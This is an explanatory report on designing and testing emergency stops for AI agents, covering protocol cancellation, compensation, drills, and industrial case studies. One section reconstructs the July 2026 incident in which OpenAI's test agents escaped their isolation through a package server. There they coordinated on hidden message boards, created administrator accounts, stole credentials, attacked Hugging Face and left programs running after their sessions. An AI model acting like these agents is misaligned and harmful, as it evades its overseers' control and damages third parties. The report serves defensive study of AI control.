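After a cancellation, the server should send no answer, and the harness should ignore any answer that still arrives. This makes sense for a web search that nobody needs any more, but for a refund, the harness may discard the confirmation that the money has gone. The shop should at least log late answers. The rules also recommend showing the user that someone has requested a cancellation, which is more accurate than showing "cancelled".

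A cancellation can arrive before the request it is meant to cancel. According to the documentation for the Model Context Protocol's Ruby toolkit, the two messages travel over the web on separate connections and may overlap. If the cancellation arrives first, the server may ignore it because it hasn't received the request yet. A refund request, for example, would then go ahead even though the program that sent it has already reported it as cancelled.

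Under Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the server can answer a request for a long job with a task number and keep working, while the harness checks its progress from time to time. Closing the connection doesn't cancel the task, because the server has already answered. The harness has to send a cancellation with the task's number. The server must acknowledge this, but the task may still end as "completed". The harness may delete its record of the task as soon as it has requested the cancellation. Deleting it after an emergency stop would be a mistake, because the shop needs the number to find out how the task ended.

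The shop should store these task numbers outside the harness from the start. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which maintains the protocol, the revision of 28 July 2026 moved tasks into a separate extension and removed the command for listing them. If a harness fails and the only copy of its task numbers is lost with it, the supervisor cannot use the protocol to find out which of the shop's tasks a server is still running.

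The Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors with coding agents, gives the sender of a cancellation more certainty about the outcome. The receiver may also carry on, but it must always answer the original request, either with its normal result or with a reply that shows the cancellation.

### Repairing what has already happened

Once a refund has gone through, the shop can only compensate for it. Before doing so, the shop should check the state of each payment. Gulf News points out that a payment instruction may be pending, completed or still possible to stop. Without this check, the shop may ask a customer to return money that never arrived.

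Compensation is easier if developers prepare it in advance. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the saga, a method that divides a long job into steps and pairs each step with an action that undoes it. If a step fails, the program runs the undo actions for the completed steps, starting with the most recent. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents. In its example, an agent reserves a hotel, a flight and a car. If the flight reservation fails, the system cancels the other reservations. The hotel may still charge a fee, which the undo action cannot recover.

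The sequence of corrections matters in the shop too. If the agent has refunded a kettle and falsely marked it as returned, staff should first take the missing kettle off sale, then correct the order record, and finally ask the customer to return the refund. If they ask for the refund first, another customer could buy the missing kettle while they wait for a reply.

The number of actions is a poor guide to how hard they are to repair. The voucher service may be able to cancel 3,600 unspent vouchers with one command. But if each of the 80 calls that passed the gateway was a refund, and it takes ten minutes to write to each customer asking for the money back, the repair will take more than 13 hours, and some customers won't return the money.

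After a stop, the agent's key is invalid and the gate refuses everything from its run, so compensating actions need their own key and run number. They can also fail. Mohammadi and colleagues' system reports three kinds of result to the operator: "clean" if every compensating action worked, "leaked" if something irreversible went through, and "unresolved" if, for instance, a compensating action failed or a fee remains.

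Mohammadi and colleagues tested their system, Atomix, on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. They made each tool call fail with a probability of 30%, sometimes after the action had already taken effect. With Atomix, the agent finished 17 of 30 tasks (57%) without leaving errors behind. With six other methods, including plain compensation, it finished between 0% and 7%. But a simpler method, which restores saved progress and repeats the work, finished 16 of 30 (53%), so this test gives no reason to prefer Atomix to that method. The two differ more on actions that restoring saved progress can't undo, such as sending an email. The failure rate was set far above what a working shop should expect, to put the methods under stress.

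### Abrupt and orderly stops

An abrupt stop can leave work half finished. Within one database, the usual protection is a transaction, a group of changes that the database applies either completely or not at all. If the harness stops partway through, the database discards the unfinished changes. No such transaction covers both the payment provider and the shop's order database, so a stop after the payment but before the shop records it can lead to a second payment.

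The shop can prepare for an abrupt stop by having the tool record each refund before paying it. The tool writes "refund:5518 started", makes the payment under the same key, and then writes "finished". After a stop, staff look for refunds that were started but not marked finished, and check each one with the provider. If the provider recognises the key, it can also refuse a second payment under it.

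The agent may also lock an order's record while working on it, so that nobody else can change it. If the harness is killed, it can't release the lock, and the customer's order could remain blocked. Giving the lock an expiry time solves this, as Kleppmann advises, but a frozen program may resume and write after its lock has expired. The database should therefore check fencing tokens as well.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can leave a system in an unsafe state that one more action would fix. For example, if the agent has switched an online shop's checkout to maintenance mode to correct a price, stopping it then leaves customers unable to buy anything. The halt notice that Munirathinam specified lets the agent take a last step, such as switching the checkout back on. The shop can also write a small program in advance to do this, with a key that permits nothing else. That program works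 even if an attacker controls the agent.

An orderly stop could then go like this:

1. The gate refuses all new actions from the run.
2. The harness waits up to 10 seconds for answers to requests it has already sent, and records them.
3. The operator kills the processes and revokes the credentials.
4. Prepared programs release locks and carry out any last step that safety requires.
5. Staff receive a list of the actions whose outcome is unknown.

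Mohammadi and colleagues use a similar order. Before their system settles a group of actions, it waits until every call in the group has returned, recorded its effect or been cancelled, and it accepts no additions after that. If an effect turns up late, the system abandons the group and starts to undo it.

Waiting for answers before killing the harness lets few extra calls go through, because the requests are already with other services. If the agent makes 20 calls a second and each takes two seconds, about 40 are under way at any moment. Killing the harness at once would mainly lose the answers, and staff would have to look up 40 outcomes. But if a command on the shop's own machines is deleting files or copying customer records, the operator should kill it immediately, because it does more damage every second.

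### Delaying what nobody can undo

Nobody can compensate for an email that discloses a customer's address, so it is best to stop it before it leaves. One method is to delay such actions. If the shop keeps outgoing emails in its own outbox for five minutes and sends two a second, the outbox always contains about 600 emails that the Stop button can delete. The 400 emails in the earlier example went out because they were waiting at the provider, where the shop could no longer reach them.

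A delay helps only if someone notices the fault before the delay ends, so it would not have helped with an error that staff discovered the next morning. Customers also have to wait, which is acceptable for a receipt but annoying for a login code. The shop can set different delays for different kinds of email, and hold any message with an attachment until a person has looked at it.

Atomix holds emails, transfers and similar actions until the whole group of steps they belong to has succeeded, rather than for a fixed time. It tells the agent that the email is queued so that the agent can carry on. In a test by Mohammadi and colleagues, it released all 500 emails that should have gone out and none of the 500 that should not have. The result depends on correct labels. If a developer labels an email as reversible, Atomix sends it at once and cannot undo it.

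If a group contains two irreversible actions, such as sending two emails, and the second fails after the first succeeds, neither Atomix nor any other system at that level can undo the first. Developers can reduce this risk by putting only one irreversible action in each group and running it last.

Card payments often have a built-in delay. The seller first gets an authorization, which reserves the money, and later captures the money. Khan advises treating the two as separate actions at the gate and asking for approval of the one that can't be withdrawn, usually the capture. If a supervisor rejects the capture, the authorization remains, so the seller still has to release the customer's money.

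Held actions should also expire. A supervisor who returns from a weekend to 200 open requests may approve them all without noticing that half are out of date. Khan therefore tested a small program that rejects any action held longer than a set time. With a limit of half a second, it rejected the action, and the gate refused a valid approval that came afterwards.

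## What did it take to stop OpenAI's agents in July 2026?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had examined an alert about agents in the same test. They began stopping the runs on 19 July, and on 29 July they were still shutting down a copy of the models responsible.

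Most of what is public about the stop comes from OpenAI, which published a technical report on 26 August. Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and transcripts for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's own investigation and its planned fixes, so the dates and counts of what was shut down come from OpenAI's own account. OpenAI says outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, helped to validate its key findings.

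The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but all of them could download software packages from a server OpenAI ran for this purpose. The agents used this server to exchange messages and to get out to the internet.

### The alert on 27 June

On 27 June a security tool detected that something in OpenAI's research environment was checking machines for open network connections. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator access to the server the day before and kept it until 5 July.

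OpenAI's report gives no reason for the advice and mentions no technical obstacle to stopping the run. Besides having the usual reasons to hesitate over an emergency stop, the staff may have thought the behaviour was normal, because hacking is expected in a hacking test.

In late May, another team had already seen an agent using the message board and found cases of internet access that the rules didn't allow. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have led to an earlier response, and that weaknesses in how it escalated them contributed to the incident.

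Stopping that one run in June would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which summarises a talk OpenAI gave in August, the model that later drove the attack had begun training on 11 June with access to the same server and its messages. Stopping only the evaluation would have left training runs connected to the server, but it would have given staff more time to find out who else was using the message board.

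### A repaired server and a resumed test

Late on 4 July, the agents overloaded the package server and it stopped working. While restoring it the next day, staff found programs that agents had installed and an administrator account that no employee had authorised. This time they took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it also paused some evaluations.

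A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 on 6 July (all times in this section are UTC), although OpenAI's blog post lists the rebuild under 8 July. Staff had blocked the route agents used to become administrators, removed the agents' shared credential, and restricted the requests agents could send. The rebuild also erased the message board as a side effect. The leaders responsible for the response didn't know about the board or understand its significance, although staff had identified it eight days earlier.

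The repairs blocked the known routes. On 6 July three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed, and on 7 July OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations. An agent reached the internet by another route at 00:06 on 8 July, about three hours after the start of the earliest run in the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied. By that afternoon, agents had set up a new message board.

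OpenAI had removed a channel and then let the same workload return. The agents still had reason to look for a way out, because many had tasks they couldn't solve. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and OpenAI later found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the new message board were among those 198. The model that drove the attack had also been in training while the old message board existed. OpenAI found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels, which erasing the messages did not undo.

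In the shop, this would be like revoking the refunds agent's payment key after a run of false refunds, then giving the same agent a new key with a lower limit. The failed connection attempts on 6 July were good evidence that staff had closed the old routes, but they couldn't show whether the agents would find another.

### How the attack wound down

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack.

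At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped running at the same time. The eleven agents that had done most to coordinate the attack had all stopped by early that morning. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. They suspect that an outside process killed the runs, because so many ended together and no agent seemed to expect it, but they did not examine how individual runs ended. Whatever stopped the agents was evidently not a response to the attack, since OpenAI did not know until 20 July that its agents were involved.

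The attack slowed but continued for another day and a half. On the afternoon of 12 July, the remaining agents collected credentials from Hugging Face servers in four cloud regions, and at 00:50 on 13 July they copied private source code. Someone watching only the number of messages could have thought the attack was nearly over before some of the most serious theft had happened.

Hugging Face, not OpenAI, ended the intrusion. On 13 July it locked out the remaining agents and contacted Modal, a cloud company, because the agents were also working from a Modal customer's account. Hugging Face also closed the weaknesses the agents had used, rebuilt the affected systems and replaced the stolen credentials, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction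 of about 17,600 actions, the last at 14:14 on 13 July.

The lockout ended the agents' access, but some kept running. One attributed the errors to an overloaded service and decided to wait until the service recovered. Another posted on the message board that its key no longer worked.

The transcripts also show several ways an agent's work outlived its run. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget, which went on to direct hundreds of others. A run ended as soon as the agent submitted its answer, so some agents that wanted to find out how OpenAI scored their tasks left small programs behind to report to the message board when the scoring began. At least one of these programs sent its report after the agent had submitted. Wijk and colleagues also traced a message to a background program that was still posting about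 three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended, but the transcript may be incomplete, so the agent may still have been running.

Other leftovers were beyond OpenAI's reach. Agents had installed a program on Hugging Face's servers, and it checked for new commands every five seconds. If OpenAI had killed every run on 12 July, those agents would have sent the program no new commands, but it would have stayed on the servers until Hugging Face removed it.

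### From the alert to the stop on 19 July

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion by an autonomous system of AI agents. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's evaluations were still running, and agents were again attacking its internal systems.

The next alert that led OpenAI to open an investigation came on 19 July.

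| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A security tool reports unusual use of accounts connected with the package server. |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and passwords. |
| 15:59 | Agents take full control of a server in OpenAI's research cluster. |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account on the package server. |
| 17:00 | Agents control the connections to a test target that other agents are using. |
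| 17:34 | Agents solve one of the hacking tasks they were set. |
| 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the ExploitGym runs. |
| 00:55, 20 July | Staff delete the administrator account. |

OpenAI first stopped runs five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. It doesn't say when staff decided to do so, so outsiders can't tell how much of the delay went into investigating and how much into working out how to stop the runs. During that time, agents read secrets that included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that agents used these credentials.

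Some of the agents active that day ran on a different internal model, so a stop aimed only at the model behind the Hugging Face attack would have missed them. These agents found a signing key, stolen by earlier agents, in the package server's storage and used it to make themselves new administrator credentials. Revoking those credentials one by one would have achieved little, because the agents could make more until somebody replaced the key.

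In the first hours of 20 July, staff shut down six pods (groups of programs that run together on a cluster) that agents had created. They disabled 311 repositories on the package server that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made. Later that day OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and cut off the research environment's outgoing connections. It blocked access to the package server and later removed the server from that environment, a much stronger measure than the repair two weeks earlier. It also arranged to remove files that agents had stored publicly with another company.

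These counts cover only what staff found. OpenAI also began rebuilding the whole compromised cluster, along with its database and storage, which would remove much of what a search had missed.

On the same day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to help revoke credentials it had found among the agents' files. Willison recounts that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them, and that this is how OpenAI learned that the attacker was its own agents.

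OpenAI's report says when staff began stopping the runs but not when an agent last acted, so it is unknown how long the agents took to stop. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, and Wijk and colleagues found no entries in the copy dated after 19 July. This is consistent with the agents stopping that evening, but the copy covers only messages on one board.

### Finding every copy of the models

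Some uses of the models continued after the evaluation ended. On 23 July OpenAI had reports that all work involving the family of internal research models had shut down, and it locked away the models' weights, the numbers that make up a model. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model that had driven the attack, and of models derived from it. It then found another checkpoint from the same family and shut it down on 29 July. A checkpoint here is a saved version of the model itself, not of an agent's progress on a task.

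The shutdown reported on 23 July therefore turned out to be incomplete. OpenAI doesn't suggest that the remaining checkpoint did any harm in the six days before it was shut down, and it doesn't explain how staff had missed it. It does say that the checkpoint had little traffic, so a search for busy workloads could easily have overlooked it. A register of running models, like the registry of agents in the joint guidance, would have been a better basis for the search. OpenAI has since put the family's checkpoints in restricted storage and removed the copies it could find from their original locations, which also makes it harder to restart one by accident.

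On 27 June, the staff had been deciding whether to stop a single evaluation run, but the eventual stop also interrupted a lot of unrelated work. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It examined each kind of work separately before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

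### OpenAI's new stopping procedures

OpenAI has since promised several changes to how it stops agents. The table lists the latest status of each, according to the company's announcements from August and September 2026.

| Change | Status |
|---|---|
| A pause if staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false | In use by 18 August |
| A company-wide tool that halts evaluations by type of workload, agent or test | In development on 26 August |
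| Automatic termination of evaluations when staff do not answer an alert | In development on 26 August |
| Clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart | In preparation on 26 August |
| Automatic stops for suspected unauthorised activity in products that use the Astra model | Announced on 1 September |

The pause rule addresses the decision that went wrong on 27 June, when the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Under the rule, a run with a severe alert should stop unless staff can establish that the alert is false. This still depends on people following the rule. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes the pause as a requirement, but OpenAI says only that staff are "expected to" pause the activity.

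The rule also gives a fast agent plenty of time to act. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring identifies a concern, and staff then have another 30 minutes to assess it. An agent could therefore keep working for an hour after the monitoring detects the concern, or longer if the pause itself takes time. On 19 July, agents took 61 minutes to go from taking over a server to controlling a test target's connections, and they created an administrator account in between.

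The alerts come from programs that examine a model's written reasoning, actions and internal signals. OpenAI requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack. For Astra, a more capable model, OpenAI requires it whenever the model uses tools. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

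OpenAI says that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company tested the monitoring on records of the incident, but it had already used those records to improve detection of this kind of behaviour, so results on a new incident could be worse. Even with an earlier alert, the pause rule would have had to work, since staff had received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue.

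The halting tool is meant to help staff find and stop everything relevant at once. On 19 July, searching by test would have found the ExploitGym runs, and searching by model would have found other uses of the models behind the attack. The tool can only stop workloads that its records identify correctly, so it could miss an unlisted checkpoint. It also wouldn't remove accounts, stolen keys or programs on other companies' servers.

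Automatic termination would stop an agent even when nobody answers an alert, for instance at night. OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without human involvement. Its products are closer to this than its research systems were in August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes monitoring that automatically stops potentially unauthorised activity. In ChatGPT and the coding product Codex, the system may ask the user to review the action before the agent continues. When a program calls the model directly, the task stops. OpenAI expects the system to interrupt some legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. In its later safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that it is deploying misalignment monitoring broadly.

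OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, two days after describing the halting tool and automatic termination as unfinished. In its post of 1 September, the company said it had first put new safety and security requirements in place, but did not say whether the halting tool or automatic termination was ready. The conditions for restarting were stricter than on 7 July, when OpenAI resumed the evaluations after repairing one server. By late August it had also added monitoring, isolated its research systems more thoroughly and tested some of the new safeguards in smaller runs.

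## Why are emergency stops so rarely exercised?

On 27 June, OpenAI's staff apparently could have stopped the run but chose to let it continue. Many organisations don't know whether they could stop an AI system, because they have never tried. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, polled more than 3,400 of them in 2026. According to *The AI Security Gap*, only 12% said that their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly.

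### Causes of neglect

The poll shows that regular testing is rare, but not why. Several causes are plausible, though nobody seems to have measured how much each one matters for agents.

A drill interrupts useful work. If the shop stops its refunds agent for half an hour on a Tuesday morning, customers wait, and staff have to look for refunds that the stop left half done. The shop learns only whether the stop works, so a drill is easy to postpone in a busy week. The interruption is worse when a platform can't stop one agent without stopping the others. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), an academic review of public information about 30 prominent agents, found that some business platforms only let a customer stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment.

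False alarms discourage people from using the stop even when they suspect a fault. A supervisor who stops a healthy agent has to explain the backlog the next morning. If she waits and the agent turns out to be faulty, people will mostly blame the agent. Suppose a stop costs 300 euros in delayed work and saves 3,000 euros if the agent is faulty. Stopping is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above 10%. But at a 10% chance, nine out of ten stops turn out to be unnecessary, so a supervisor who follows this rule will often look wrong. If her managers criticise each false alarm, she will learn to wait until she is certain.

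Often nobody is responsible for the emergency stop as a whole. Stopping the refunds agent involves the developers who run the harness, the finance department that manages the payment key, and the courier company. Each can assume that somebody else has tested the full procedure. In a preview of its poll, ISACA (2026) reported that 20% of respondents didn't know who would be responsible if an AI system caused serious harm. Another 28% named the board or executives, 18% the head of technology and 13% the head of security. A company that hasn't settled who would answer for harm has probably not settled who maintains the Stop button either, although the two responsibilities are different.

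Staff may also fear that the stop will do more damage than the fault. They can be right. For example, if the checkout uses the same payment key as the agent, revoking the key to stop the agent will also stop the checkout. Without a drill, nobody knows what else the stop will break, and that uncertainty gives staff a reason not to use it. A supervisor who has once stopped the agent on a quiet morning and seen the checkout keep working has less to fear.

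Finally, normal operation never runs the emergency stop code. The shop's payment tool runs hundreds of times a day, so if an update breaks it, customers complain within the hour. The code that revokes the payment key runs only when someone presses Stop, so an update can break it without anyone noticing. Such faults build up even in a company whose managers welcome drills and forgive false alarms.

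### How a working switch decays

Suppose the shop tests its Stop button in January and everything works. Over the rest of the year, the people around it make ordinary changes.

| Month | Change | Effect on the Stop button |
|---|---|---|
| March | The finance department replaces the payment key. | Stop revokes the old key, and the agent keeps paying with the new one. |
| May | A new version of the framework starts helper agents as separate processes. | Stop ends the main agent's process, and the helpers carry on. |
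| July | Developers move the nightly job to a new server. | Stop disables the job's entry on the old server, and the new one keeps paying the queue. |
| September | The only employee who can log in to the courier's business account leaves. | Nobody can cancel the agent's bookings. |

Each change passes its own tests, because those tests check that refunds and bookings work. In October, pressing the button still changes the dashboard to "stopped". Each of the four faults would be quick to fix once someone found it.

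Good security practice can make an emergency stop go out of date faster. If an organization follows the NCSC's advice to use short-lived credentials, the keys on a saved list expire within days or hours, so the stop has to look up the agent's current credentials when someone presses the button.

### Knight Capital

At Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, a control that stopped orders deteriorated unnoticed for seven years, according to the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

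Knight's order router split each customer's order to buy or sell shares into smaller orders and sent them to the exchanges. An old feature of the router, Power Peg, used a counter to stop once it had traded as many shares as the customer wanted. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete. This had no effect at the time because Knight wasn't using Power Peg.

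In late July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once turned on Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, customers' orders with that setting reached the eighth server, which started Power Peg and kept sending orders without counting the shares it had already traded. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

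Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Senior staff saw an unusually large position building up at the opening, but they couldn't quickly tell where it came from. Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, so its technology staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working. Orders reaching those servers then triggered Power Peg there too.

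Knight's staff had no prepared emergency stop and tried to repair a live system before they understood what was wrong with it, so the case is not an example of an emergency stop failing. They could have disconnected the router from the market without a diagnosis. If the trades came at a steady pace, doing so after ten minutes would have prevented more than three-quarters of them. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

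### Cloudflare

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had a kill switch that its staff had used several times. On 5 December 2025, the switch caused an outage (Cloudflare, 2025).

The switch disables individual rules in the system that checks incoming web requests. Staff were using it that morning to turn off an internal testing tool that didn't support another change they were making, not to respond to an emergency. The tool depended on an "execute" rule, which makes the system run a second set of rules. Staff followed the standard procedure, but nobody had ever applied the switch to a rule of this type.

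The software skipped the rule, as it should have. The code that processes results then tried to read the results of the "execute" rule. They didn't exist because the rule hadn't run, so the code failed with an error. Visitors to the affected websites got an error page. The affected customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare served, and the outage lasted about 25 minutes. The mistake had been in the code for many years.

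The switch used a system that sends changes to all of Cloudflare's servers within seconds. An emergency stop needs this speed, but the speed also meant that the error reached every vulnerable server before anyone could notice it on a few. Staff made the change at 08:47 UTC, alarms went off at 08:50, and staff had fully reversed it by 09:12. *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity blog, 2025) discusses the episode under the heading "Burned by a system designed to improve reliability".

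The switch had been tested only on the types of rule involved in its earlier successes. Similarly, people may have used the shop's Stop button to end fifty ordinary runs but never pressed it while a run was waiting for approval or had helpers at work. Cloudflare's *Code Orange Fail Small complete* reports that the company has since made configuration changes safer, revised its emergency procedures and added measures to keep old weaknesses from returning.

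### The chance that a stop fails when someone needs it

Chemical plants have the same difficulty with emergency shutdown valves. A valve may stand open for years, and nobody can tell by looking at it whether it will still close. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, explains that the probability of a hidden fault rises over time until a test reveals it and someone repairs it.

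A simple formula estimates the average of this probability. Suppose hidden faults arise at a rate of r per year, and someone tests the stop every T years and immediately repairs whatever the test reveals. Just after a test, the chance that the stop is faulty is zero. After t years it is 1 − e^(−rt), which is close to rt when rt is small. The chance therefore rises in almost a straight line from zero to rT just before the next test, and its average is half of that:

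average chance of failure ≈ rT/2

An emergency can come at any time between tests, so this average is also the chance that the stop fails when someone needs it. With 0.2 hidden faults a year, or one every five years, the results are as follows.

| Time between tests | Average chance of failure |
|---|---|
| One year | 10% |
| Six months | 5% |
| One month | 0.8% |
| One week | 0.2% |

If nobody ever tests the stop, the chance that it is faulty reaches 63% after five years.

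The rate of 0.2 is only an illustration and may be far too low for an agent that developers change every few weeks. The shop's button developed four faults in one year. At that rate, rT is too large for the simple formula, but the exact calculation gives an average chance of failure of about 75% with yearly tests and 15% with monthly ones.

The formula's most important assumption is that the test can reveal the fault. HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example* illustrates this with an invented valve that develops 0.016 hidden faults a year. With a full test every four years, its average chance of failure is 3.2%. A partial test can detect 0.009 of those 0.016 faults, and adding one every three months reduces the average chance of failure to 1.5%. Running the partial test every hour would still leave it at 1.4%, because the remaining faults stay hidden until the next full test.

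A drill on a copy of the refunds agent, with a dummy payment key, can show that the harness no longer ends helper agents, but not that the button revokes the wrong live key. If faults that the copy can reveal arise at a rate of 0.15 a year and other faults at 0.05, and the shop tests the copy monthly and the real system yearly, the average chance of failure is about 3%, with 0.6% from the first group and 2.5% from the second. If the shop never tests the real system, the chance of a fault that the copy can't reveal reaches 14% after three years, however often the shop drills on the copy.

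Some parts are hard to test fully. HSE's examples include components that a test would destroy and others that staff can't test in the usual way while the plant is running. For the shop, testing the permanent closure of the agent's courier login would destroy the login.

The formula also assumes that faults arise at a steady rate. An agent's faults tend to follow changes, so a test straight after the framework update in May would be more useful than one on a fixed date in August. The formula holds only if repairs are quick compared with the time between tests, the test itself causes no new faults, and emergencies are rare. HSE restricts it to systems that face at most one emergency a year, and no more than two for every test. If emergencies are more frequent than tests, people will discover most faults during an emergency.

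### How many organisations can stop an agent quickly?

Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (November 2026) reported that only 6% of organisations could revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour. The figure comes from a survey that the polling company Opinion Matters conducted for Gravitee in October, covering 900 senior technology leaders, 600 in the United States and 300 in Britain. Gravitee sells software for managing and controlling agents, so it benefits when companies think their controls are inadequate. Its announcement doesn't give the wording of the question.

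In the same survey, 58% said they had already revoked an agent's access during a live incident. Many organisations have therefore used at least this part of a kill switch, though presumably few did so within an hour. Fewer than one in ten had a named person formally accountable for what their agents do, which supports the view that lack of ownership is part of the problem.

Other surveys give higher figures. *Global CISO Insights 2026* comes from Okta, which sells software for managing logins and identities. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports on a survey by Salt Security, also a vendor. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* describes another survey of businesses.

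| Source | Result |
|---|---|
| Gravitee | 6% can revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour |
| Okta | 26% can revoke it within minutes, and 55% within hours |
| ITPro, on Salt Security's survey | 17.5% can automatically stop an agent that behaves unexpectedly |
| SecureWorld | 32% can automatically detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope action within minutes |
| ISACA | 32% believe they could halt an AI system within an hour, 7% say it would take longer, and 56% don't know |

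Gravitee's 6% within an hour and Okta's 26% within minutes can't both be right for the same group of companies. The surveys asked different people different questions, and revoking access differs from containing an action. All of them also rely on what respondents believe, and someone whose company has never stopped an agent is guessing how long it would take. They may be thinking of the time until the dashboard shows "stopped".

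ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals* (2026) found that 39% didn't know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. Many of them may not have been in a position to know, though a colleague might have been. The survey covered AI systems in general, not just agents. It is the largest of the polls and the least tied to a product, although ISACA sells training and certificates in AI security.

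*The 2025 AI Agent Index* is independent of the vendors and doesn't rely on what customers believe. Of the 30 agents it covers, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four had none even though they could work autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. Staufer, Feng and colleagues note in *Further Details* that the index describes the products as they were on 31 December 2025, so some may have changed. The index also covers only documentation, so an agent may have a stop that its developer hasn't described. Khan's tests of six frameworks showed that a documented stop may still let actions through.

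None of these sources timed a real stop. They give good reason to think many organisations are unprepared, but a figure as exact as 6% deserves little weight.

### When drills do more harm than good

Live drills can cause the kind of damage they are meant to prevent. Kim, Martorell and colleagues studied this problem for the American nuclear regulator in *Including Test Errors in Evaluating Surveillance Test Intervals*. A test of safety equipment may set off an unnecessary reactor shutdown, wear the equipment out, or leave it in the wrong state. The equipment may also be unavailable during the test.

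One of the tests they examined checks the valves that shut off steam from the reactor. They estimated a nearly 7% chance that a single test would disturb the plant enough to require a reactor shutdown. They compared the risk from these disturbances with the risk avoided by finding faulty valves. Testing every three months was beneficial overall, but testing more often than every 54 days did more harm than good. At least one plant was testing every two weeks.

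Testing doesn't wear software out, but people can restore it wrongly afterwards. In October 2011, Knight Capital used test data in a weekend disaster recovery drill. One of its trading desks was still using that data when the market opened on Monday, and the company lost nearly $7.5 million.

How often the shop should drill therefore depends on what a drill costs, including any damage it might do. Suppose the shop needs an emergency stop once every four years, and a failed stop costs 40,000 euros, roughly a long weekend of false refunds at 600 euros an hour. With 0.2 hidden faults a year, the formula gives the expected loss from failed stops, and the last two columns add the cost of the drills.

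| Time between drills | Yearly loss from failed stops | Total if a drill costs 200 euros | Total if a drill costs 10 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1,000 euros | 1,200 euros | 1,010 euros |
| Six months | 500 euros | 900 euros | 520 euros |
| One month | 83 euros | 2,483 euros | 203 euros |
| One week | 19 euros | 10,419 euros | 539 euros |

The objection to frequent drills is correct if a drill costs 200 euros, because monthly drills are then worse than yearly ones. If the shop can cut the cost to 10 euros, monthly drills become the best of the four options.

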